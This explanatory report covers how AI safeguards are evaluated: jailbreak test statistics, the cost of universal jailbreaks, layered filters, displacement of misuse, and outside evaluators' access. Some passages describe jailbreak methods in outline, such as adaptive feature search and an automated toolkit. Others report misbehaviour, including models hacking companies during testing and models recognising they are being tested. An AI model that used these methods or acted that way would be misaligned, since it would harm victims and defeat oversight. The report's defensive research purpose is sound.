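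Attempts also have to be independent. If the company wrote 30 requests and had a program reword each one 100 times, all the rewordings of a given request might succeed or fail together. The test would then provide little more evidence than 30 independent attempts, with an upper bound of about 10%.

### Attackers who learn from refusals

Even with 3,000 independent requests, the 0.1% bound applies only to future requests that resemble a random draw from the same mix. Real attackers do not choose at random, because they keep using methods that seem to work and may share successful ones with others.

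Suppose a request has ten features, each with two versions, and only one of the 1,024 combinations gets through a safeguard. Someone who tries combinations at random without repeating any needs about 500 attempts on average. Someone who can tell from each reply whether the last change helped could alter one feature at a time and succeed within 11 attempts. Once someone publishes the successful combination, the next person needs only one. A test using random combinations would put the safeguard's failure rate at about 0.1% in all three cases.

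When attackers adapt, it makes more sense to count attackers than requests. Suppose ten independent teams, all similar to the attackers the company worries about, try for 40 hours each and all fail. The exact version of the formula then gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, on the share of such teams that would succeed. Sending more requests per team does not lower this figure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% would succeed, the company would need 59 teams to try and all fail. Few companies could hire that many skilled testers, so companies usually report how much effort attacks require instead.

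### How much effort current safeguards require

The UK AI Security Institute tested more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years and found ways past the safeguards of every one. But for some kinds of request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), written by a member of the institute's staff, gives what appear to be the times behind that ratio, 10 minutes for the older model and seven hours for the newer one. It also reports that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company that reported only the five hours would mislead readers about its protection against other harms, such as fraud.

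More capable models are not reliably better at resisting attacks. Davies found that capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and attributed improvements in resistance to investment in safeguards.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known techniques and used it to send several hundred thousand prompts to four models. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

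These estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from the results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's playbook describes how expert testers from the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for malicious cybersecurity requests in GPT-5.5, a slightly older model, then built a tool that preserved and reused it throughout long tasks. So FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol with an automatic toolkit does not show that a skilled team would fail.

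Whether $14,000 is enough protection depends on the attacker. That cost would probably deter someone acting alone on impulse. A fraud ring that used one successful attack against 1,000 targets would pay $14 per target, unless the developer noticed and fixed the weakness first.

### Retesting and reporting the gaps

A test result applies to one version of the model and safeguard. The company should retest when it changes the model, adjusts the filter, or adds tools or languages. Each retest should include harmless requests, because a stricter filter may stop more scams by blocking more of everything.

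Repeating only the attacks that worked last time can miss weaknesses, because the developer may have blocked those particular attacks but not similar ones. Suppose testers find 40 successful attacks, show the developer 20 and keep the other 20 secret. After the fix, none of the 20 known attacks works, but nine of the secret ones still do, so the developer has fixed only about half of the wider problem.

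Testers should also check that the safeguard is running everywhere it should be. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological-weapons misuse in May 2025. The filters were off for 133 million conversations with contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even thorough testing of the filter would not have revealed this. A company could find such gaps by choosing a harmless test message that the filter should always block and sending it through every product and internal tool.

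OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators report the exact model, settings, tools, safeguards and budget, along with the claim they are testing. These details can change what a comparison means. Artificial Analysis, for example, tests closed models through the companies' own services but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters. This is realistic because an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters out, but it means the difference in results between closed and open-weight models is partly due to the filters.

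In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what an evaluation measured and which claims the results support. The romance-scam report might state that testers held English text conversations of up to ten messages but did not test voice calls, other languages or users who return over several weeks. A bank could then see that it has no evidence about telephone scams.

### What companies say would be enough

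If a company decides what counts as adequate only after seeing the test results, it can lower the standard to fit them. Many leading developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

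The criteria include a maximum acceptable risk and pairs of thresholds, which require a model's safeguards to reach a stated strength if the model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. No company scored 25% or more on defining the risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. In the romance-scam example, a company could claim to have kept a promise of "robust safeguards" after almost any test result, but a test could show that it had broken a promise that "at most 5% of fraudsters succeed in an evening". Vague wording also makes California's SB 53 harder to enforce. The law lets the state fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise that can't be measured.

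These scores describe written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers the thresholds. Companies could therefore improve by copying each other, but they would still fall well short of a full score. Companies have since revised some thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to those for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

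### Safety cases and the main objection to them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues list the usual arguments for advanced AI: the model is unable to do the harm, safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could do it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. The romance-scam company's chatbot can write love letters, so the company has to rely on the argument about safeguards. It would need to show that its testers resemble real fraudsters, that few of them succeeded, and that the safeguard runs in every conversation.

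Anthropic's August report has much the same form. Its section on misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, sets out eight numbered claims with supporting arguments and limitations. One limitation is that models may recognize they are being tested more often than the company believes. This format lets readers see which claims the conclusion depends on and how uncertainty accumulates. If an argument depends on five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 59%.

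The main objection is that a company could assemble equally convincing evidence that an unsafe system is safe. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this objection in *nostalgebraist's shortform* about the Claude 4 system card, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model. The blogger doubts that the model was dangerously deceptive, but points out that Anthropic might have observed the same results if it had been.

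This objection is stronger the more often an unsafe system would pass the tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the romance-scam safeguard is inadequate, and an adequate one would pass 95% of the time. If an inadequate one would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the safeguard is inadequate to only 8.6%. If an inadequate one would pass 10% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to 1.2%.

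A company can estimate that pass rate by secretly weakening the safeguard in 20 ways and asking testers to judge each version. If they catch 18, the estimated pass rate for such flaws is 10%. Flaws the company did not think of may be harder to catch, which is a reason to involve outsiders. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The reviewers had access to five passages missing from a public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

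## Finding out whether a safeguard reduces harm in use

The romance-scam company's tests measure its safeguard's efficacy, such as how often hired testers get a usable script, but not its effectiveness, which depends on how many people keep their money because of it. To estimate effectiveness, researchers have to compare the harm with the safeguard to the harm that would have happened without it, including harm done through other services that a fraudster might use instead.

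A safeguard can do well in tests but prevent little harm if people use the model in a different set-up. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) scored about 60,000 answers from six models, some given directly and some produced inside software that organises a model's work. When the software split each request into parts and delegated them separately, the share of safe answers fell by 7.3 percentage points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 requests. Two other ways of organising the work changed the share by less than one point.

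The users may also differ from the testers. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that a model can pass standard safety tests and then reach vulnerable users through another company's companion app.

### When blocked users go elsewhere

Displacement is the movement of blocked misuse to another model or tool. Suppose fraudsters send a chatbot 1,000 requests, each of which would lead to one scam, and a filter blocks 800 of them. If 60% of the blocked requests succeed on another model, 480 of those scams happen anyway. Adding the 200 that the filter missed gives 680, so harm falls by 32%:

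reduction in harm = share blocked × (1 − share displaced) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32

The company would see a fall of 80% in its own records. A better filter that blocked 95% of requests would increase the true reduction only to 38%. With the original filter, the reduction would be 56% if other developers added filters too, so that only 30% of the blocked requests succeeded elsewhere. If 60% still succeeded elsewhere and the other model helped fraudsters take twice as much from each victim, displacement would raise total losses by 16%.

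### Layers that fail together

Developers often combine several safeguards, such as refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers. Suppose each of these three layers misses 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But the layers may share a weakness, for example if all were trained mainly on English. If 5% of harmful requests get past all three as a result, that is 50 times as many. Testing each layer separately would show a 10% miss rate in both cases.

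Testers can find out whether the layers' failures overlap by recording every layer's decision on every request, even after one layer has blocked it. In the example with the shared weakness, the second layer catches 90% of all harmful requests but only about 47% of those that the first layer missed. The third catches about 5% of those that the first two missed. A fourth filter with the same weakness would add almost nothing. The company would probably gain more from a different kind of protection, such as looking for accounts that send similar love letters to dozens of people.

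### Introducing a safeguard in stages

Researchers can study a safeguard through a staggered rollout, as they do with workplace AI tools, by comparing regions that have it with regions still waiting for it. Even when the company chooses the order at random, the comparison can mislead if the safeguard also affects the waiting regions. Suppose two groups of regions each have 100 scams a month, and one group gets the filter from the earlier example. If the displaced fraudsters switch to accounts in the other group, the protected regions have 20 scams and the unprotected ones 148. The filter appears to reduce scams by 86%, but the total has fallen only from 200 to 168. Researchers therefore need to check whether harm in the waiting regions rises when the rollout begins.

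Laws that take effect in different places at different times allow similar comparisons. Since January 2023, more than 20 US states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. These laws provide unusually clear evidence of displacement, though they don't concern AI. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) estimated what would have happened in these states without the laws, using a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of states that had no such law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were 51% lower than expected. Searches for a large site that did not comply were 48.1% higher, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were 23.6% higher.

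These percentages don't show how much total use changed. Combined searches for the two sites fell by 31% if the complying site originally received 80% of them, but by only 1.5% if it received half. Lang and colleagues think overall consumption probably decreased. But the searches include those by adults, so the study can't show how many children the laws kept away from pornography. The laws may also cause wider harm. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that lawmakers may be tempted to ban VPNs, which many employees need for work.

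### Comparing similar users or countries

Researchers can also compare people who have a safeguard with similar people who don't, such as teenagers whose parents have linked the family's chatbot accounts and teenagers whose parents haven't. But parents who link accounts may supervise their children more closely in other ways, which would make the safeguard look better than it is. They may also have linked the accounts because they were already worried, which would make it look worse than it is.

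A cut-off can provide a fairer comparison. If a company bans every account with a risk score of 90 or more, the people behind accounts scoring 89 and 90 are probably similar. Researchers could compare how many fraud reports banks later receive about each group. They would need the banks' records because a banned user may open a new account or switch to another company. The result would apply only to borderline accounts, not to the most determined fraudsters.

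AI companies report how many accounts they ban, but these counts don't show whether harm fell. The independent research on bans covers online communities rather than chatbot accounts, and its results are mixed. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reviews studies in which bans reduced activity and abuse on the original platform, and others in which users moved to less visible places. MrDeepfakes, which became one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that when the model-sharing site CivitAI banned deepfakes of real people, users moved about 5,000 deepfake models to another site, Hugging Face.

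Comparing countries avoids some problems of comparing individuals, because a national law applies to careful and careless parents alike. But a country may pass a law because the harm is rising there, and other policies may change at the same time. The comparison is more convincing if harm followed the same trend in both countries for several years before the law. Even then, it can miss harm that crosses borders, such as scams run from abroad.

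### Sudden changes in law or policy

When a rule takes effect on a single day, researchers can measure the same people before and after. Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect on 10 December 2025. *Early days, early insights* (2026), from the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, compares survey answers from 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the ban with their answers about three months after it.

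| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used Pinterest, which the ban did not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, but this doesn't show that losing an account has no effect, because the share of children with accounts fell by only about ten percentage points. If losing an account raised a child's wellbeing by five points on some scale, the average for all children would rise by only half a point.

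A simple before-and-after comparison also picks up the effects of anything else that changed in between. The Australian summer holidays fell between the two surveys, and the children grew a few months older. The University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) also reports little change in use, among 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. The sample includes 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the ban does not cover, so a change only among the younger participants would be easier to attribute to the ban. But older teenagers may also use a platform less if their younger friends leave it.

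Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied two sudden changes that affected AI-generated content directly. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later, the site MrDeepfakes closed after a service provider cut it off. The researchers followed three other sites for 48 weeks and built a synthetic control for each deepfake section from other sexual content on the same site.

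| Site and measure | Average weekly difference from expected | Rank in placebo test |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfake posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, posts tagged as AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| 4chan, posts on a request board | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

In a placebo test, researchers repeat the analysis as if the change had affected each of the other sections instead. If the deepfake section departs from its expected path more than any of the others, chance is a less likely explanation. A section would rank first of 27 by chance about 4% of the time and first of 10 by chance 10% of the time, so the 4chan result is weaker. Posts that Site B users tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities" showed no significant change.

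Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites, but this does not seem to explain the whole increase there. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in its seven years, or about 134 a week, while Site A alone gained more than five times as many. Better image generators could have increased deepfake posts without affecting other sexual content, and the synthetic control would have counted that increase as an effect of the law and the closure. Activity on Site A also began to rise in mid-March, before the House vote, perhaps because users expected the law or because a British law was coming into force. The study is therefore better evidence that deepfakes did not decline on these sites than that the law and the closure caused the whole increase. It ended in September 2025, too early to measure the effects of lasting enforcement.

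### Tracing harmful material to its source

Some AI-generated images carry metadata or a watermark, a hidden pattern identifying the model that made them. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that developers and policymakers can use these marks to see which models are producing abusive images. Investigators could also use them to compare how much harmful material comes from a model before and after it gets a new safeguard, with other models as controls.

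Suppose investigators find 1,000 abusive images a month, of which 300 come from model A. After model A gets a filter, they find 100 images a month from it and 850 from other models. Model A's images have fallen by two thirds, but the total has fallen by only 5%. If the other models' output would have grown anyway, the filter may have prevented more images than the 5% drop suggests.

The number of traced images can also fall because the marks are disappearing. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded marked content from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of it as AI-generated, and commonly removed the marks after upload. Investigators can estimate how many images they fail to trace by uploading harmless marked images. If 40% of those keep their marks and investigators have traced 100 images, the estimated total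 is about 250. The true number is probably higher, because offenders have more reason to remove marks than testers do.

### Do labels on AI content protect people?

Labels can help only viewers who see them. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts on topics related to public risks, such as elections and health, and had experts examine 500 of them. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

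Even where a label appears, it may not change the outcome that matters. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with a representative sample of UK adults, found that people rated information as less accurate when it carried an AI label. They were also less interested in the policy it described, but the label had no significant effect on their support for the policy.

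Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite research in which labels made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label. If a label reduced belief in a deepfake by ten percentage points but its absence increased belief by two, labelling a third of deepfakes would reduce average belief by only two points (0.33 × 10 − 0.67 × 2). In an experiment that showed people only labelled deepfakes, the reduction would be ten points.

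Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, showed users a banner reminding them that it forbids AI-generated posts. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that the banner reduced the number of posts flagged as AI-generated without significantly affecting how many questions received answers. This is the company's own account, and the quoted passage gives no figures. The company compared users who saw the banner with users who did not, but some users may have kept posting AI-generated text and learned to disguise it.

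### Protections for minors

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a default mode for users under 18. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) describes a test by Common Sense Media, an online safety group. The group's researchers created more than a dozen teenage accounts, linked them to parents' accounts, and posed as teenagers in crisis before and after the launch. In the new mode, the chatbot refused sexual role-play and gave better answers in crises. But it still talked like a friend, and parents rarely received alerts about conversations that suggested self-harm or an eating disorder.

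OpenAI objected that linking accounts takes several hours and that the researchers had not waited long enough. Common Sense Media replied that several accounts still sent no alerts after the waiting period. Both sides could settle this by repeating the test and recording when each link became active. Testing the live product can reveal faults that a test of the model alone would miss, but these results are still about efficacy and don't show whether the new mode has reduced harm among real teenagers.

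Age limits also depend on knowing who is a minor. The companion chatbot company Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) calls enforcement of the ban weak and reports anecdotally that young people still have access. If 40% of minors claim to be adults and all minors face the same risk, a safeguard that covers only users registered as minors could prevent at most 60% of the harm to minors.

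An evaluation should also count what minors lose when a safeguard restricts a chatbot. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports that some users of companion chatbots supported stronger protection but described sudden restrictions as the loss of something that helped them cope. Another user reported that a chatbot continued sexual role-play after learning that the user was underage. An evaluation should therefore measure both sexual content and user satisfaction, because either measure alone could miss one of these problems.

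### When withholding a safeguard is unethical

Researchers should not withhold a safeguard if they have good reason to believe it prevents serious harm, especially when the victims would be people who never agreed to take part. For example, a company could not ethically turn off its protection against child sexual abuse images for half its users to count the additional victims. Withholding a safeguard is easier to justify when experts disagree about whether it helps and any harm would be minor and reversible, as when comparing two wordings of a label.

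Researchers can often keep the existing protection for everyone and randomly give some people an additional one. They can also randomise encouragement to use a safeguard. Suppose a company lets all families link their accounts but sends a reminder to 10,000 of 20,000 families, chosen at random. In the reminded group, 40% of families link their accounts and 9.1% of teenagers later report a distressing conversation. In the other group, 10% of families link their accounts and 10% of teenagers report a distressing conversation. The reminder increased linking by 30 percentage points and reduced reports of distress by 0.9 points, so linking reduced these reports by about three points (0.9/0.3) in families that linked because of the reminder. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 5.7 points. This estimate would be wrong if the reminder also helped in other ways, for example by prompting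 parents to talk to their children.

Accidental lapses in safeguards can provide evidence too. For example, some contractor conversations ran without Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, and Anthropic could search them for requests that the filters would have blocked. But contractors may misuse a model less often than the public does, so finding few such requests would not show that the filters are unnecessary.

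Testing a safeguard is sometimes illegal. In the United States, developers may not generate child sexual abuse images to find out whether a model can make them. Kale and colleagues report that developers either test with harmless substitutes or avoid this testing entirely. In their own substitute experiment, they trained image models on separate pictures of blonde people and people wearing glasses. The models could then produce blonde people wearing glasses, although the training data contained no such pictures. This suggests that a model could combine what it learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children, even if its developer had removed all abuse images from the training data. Tests with substitutes can't measure how often a model would produce the illegal images.

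### Why open-weight models make effectiveness harder to observe

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer has no record of their requests, no accounts to ban, and no way to introduce a new filter in stages. The United Nations panel points out that developers cannot withdraw a model after releasing it openly. Users can also remove its safeguards, and Kale and colleagues note that users can easily reverse safety training by training the model further. How well the safeguards work in the original model may therefore be a poor guide to how well they work in the versions people use.

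Displacement is also harder to see. If the 480 scams in the filter example moved to a model on the fraudsters' own computers, no company's records would include them. By contrast, *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) cites an estimate that people used Grok, which runs on its developer's computers, to generate 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Researchers can count images generated on people's own computers only if someone shares them.

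Surveys of victims avoid this problem because they count harm regardless of which model caused it. Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which one in 17 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nude images. Researchers would need about 1,900 teenagers in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third fall from that level. They should ask about the past year, because the share of teenagers who have ever been victims would fall slowly even if new cases stopped. A survey would not show which safeguard caused any fall, so researchers would still need to compare places that adopted a given safeguard at different times.

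Online forums are another source of evidence. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board and found that 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes. Counting such requests can reveal changes in demand without access to the models, but it misses people who don't need to ask because they generate the images themselves.

### Measuring governance by its effects

Laws and company policies are also safeguards, and the United Nations panel warns that they could become symbolic because people rarely measure their real-world effects. The panel plans to publish briefs on specific issues, and one may cover the evaluation of governance instruments.

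The Australian evaluation separates what a policy delivers from the changes that follow. The same approach would work for AI:

| Policy | Input | What it delivers | Change in behaviour | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on deepfakes | Platforms with a labelling policy | Share of deepfakes with a label | Share of viewers who recognise a deepfake | Number of people whom deepfakes deceive |
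| Age limits on companion chatbots | Spending on age checks | Share of minors without access | Time minors spend on these and other chatbots | Rates of self-harm and loneliness |
| Filters against scams | Number of companies with filters | Share of scam requests blocked | Share of fraudsters who switch models | Money lost to scams |

The last column matters most, but the earlier ones help explain a disappointing result. If scam losses do not fall, the filters may have blocked too little or the fraudsters may have gone elsewhere, and these problems have different remedies.

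A useful measure also has to include a comparison. A 20% fall in deepfake reports doesn't show that the law worked, because reports might have fallen anyway or victims might have stopped reporting. A better measure would compare the share of teenagers who were victims in the past year with the share expected from similar places without the law. It would cover all models and websites, and evaluators would report the law's costs alongside it.

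Governments need to start measuring before a policy takes effect. The eSafety Commissioner surveyed 4,121 children and their parents before Australia's ban, and plans to follow them for two years. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate study that will measure young adolescents' mental health in four waves. A government planning an AI law could add questions about chatbots, deepfakes and scams to an existing national survey a year in advance.

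## Getting access to evidence that companies hold

Researchers can ask teenagers about deepfakes without an AI company's permission. But they need a company's help to find out how many people asked its model to make one, how many of those requests its filter blocked, and what the model would have produced without the filter.

| Study | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| How common a harm is among users | Usage logs that count people as well as conversations | The AI company, or the firm whose app people use |
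| Uplift on dangerous tasks | A version of the model without safeguards | The developer |
| Effectiveness of a safeguard | Filter decisions, banned accounts and dates of changes, plus records of the harm | The developer; banks, police or hospitals for the harm |
| Whether a published safety claim is sound | Internal test results, including unpublished ones | The developer and any testers it hired |
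| Pace of AI research, or misbehaviour during testing | Records of internal use and scores of unreleased models | The developer |
| Effects on jobs or health | Usage linked to payroll or medical records | AI companies, employers and health services each hold a part |

Records of internal use matter because companies often run models differently in private. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI has warned that developers have run models internally without key safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). When Claude models hacked three companies during testing, they were running without the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions, so tests of the public chatbot could not have measured that risk.

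### Why companies refuse

Companies can refuse access on grounds of privacy, security, trade secrets or legal risk. Privacy is usually the easiest of these concerns to address. For example, someone studying how often people discuss suicide with a chatbot needs only totals, which the company can calculate on its own computers without sharing the chat logs. Removing names from the logs before sharing them would not protect privacy well enough, because people also mention their illnesses, employers and families.

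Security is harder, because a stolen model without safeguards could help criminals. Theft is less likely if evaluators work on the company's premises and equipment. Even then, each person with access adds some risk.

Trade secrets are the biggest obstacle to access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that the information a company most wants to protect can also be evidence about a model's risks. For example, if a new training method makes models improve much faster, safety researchers and rival companies will both want to know about it. A confidentiality agreement can let an evaluator see the method, but everyone else then has to trust the evaluator's conclusions.

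Legal risk affects both researchers and companies. A researcher who tries to get past a chatbot's safeguards may break its terms of use, and the company can remove that risk by promising not to sue. The company may fear that a finding will be used against it in court. No agreement should fully remove that fear, because a company that could not be held liable for a known danger would have less reason to fix it.

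### Aggregated conversations and secure data rooms

In the simplest arrangement, all conversations stay inside the company. A program sorts them by topic, and the company publishes the number in each topic. Google and Anthropic have published this kind of data on how people use AI at work.

The company still chooses the topics, the sorting program and the smallest group it will report. If it publishes only topics that involve at least 1,000 users, a new investment scam that has reached 400 will not appear in the table, although 400 victims would justify a warning. Outsiders also can't tell how often the program sorts conversations wrongly unless someone independent reads a sample.

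A secure data room allows more detailed work. Researchers analyse individual records on a system they cannot copy data from, and staff check each result before releasing it. Statistical offices already give researchers access to tax and health records this way. Staff need to check the results because totals that look harmless separately can reveal confidential information when combined. If one table shows that 12 people in a town discussed self-harm with a chatbot, and another shows 11 after leaving out everyone over 80, then one of the 12 is over 80 and may be easy to identify.

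Data rooms also let researchers link data from different sources. An AI company and a health service could replace names with matching codes, so that researchers could see whether mental health crises followed heavy chatbot use without learning who the patients were. The company would still decide which data to include and how long to keep them, so if it deleted conversations after 30 days, researchers could not study a year of use.

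Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. AVERI, an auditing organisation founded by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, argues that credible audits depend on deep and secure access to non-public information.

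### Evaluators inside the company

Some questions require access to staff and unreleased models. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Reuters reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks.

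OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. The terms differ in what evaluators see and what they can publish:

| Arrangement | What evaluators see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material on a narrow question, such as one chapter of a risk report | Whether the evaluator can publish |
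| Anthropic, second tier | More internal information | Redactions, which evaluators can publicly challenge |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Redactions in narrow categories set in advance, which METR can publicly challenge |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Redactions of confidential information, and some use of what staff say |

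thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of its chief executive's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but it also lets OpenAI hold back something that only an employee would reveal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

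Anyone judging such an agreement can compare it with the terms METR proposed in October: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly speeds up AI development, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared safeguards. This investigation was separate from the employee-level access that Anthropic announced in October.

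METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data about training methods, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

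METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

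The interval does not cover all of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

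In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could have interpreted the trend as steady progress with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. Access to the scores of unreleased models makes that interpretation much less plausible.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR found such answers hard to interpret, and the developers in its own 2025 trial had misjudged how AI affected their speed. Even if staff were right about their own work, Anthropic's models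 would not necessarily improve 12 times as fast, because experiments still need time on the company's computers.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, especially as much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

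The redactions matter most for judging future progress. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the following 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. Readers therefore have an estimate of past progress, with an interval, but can't properly check the part of the argument about whether progress will get even faster.

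Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would help other developers speed up too and increase the danger. That is a good reason to hide a training method, but a weaker one to hide how strongly a piece of evidence supports METR's conclusion, if METR can describe this without revealing the method. METR says that some of the redactions are hard even to describe without giving away sensitive information.

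METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version as saying that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was correct for that indicator, but "about two" would have been more informative.

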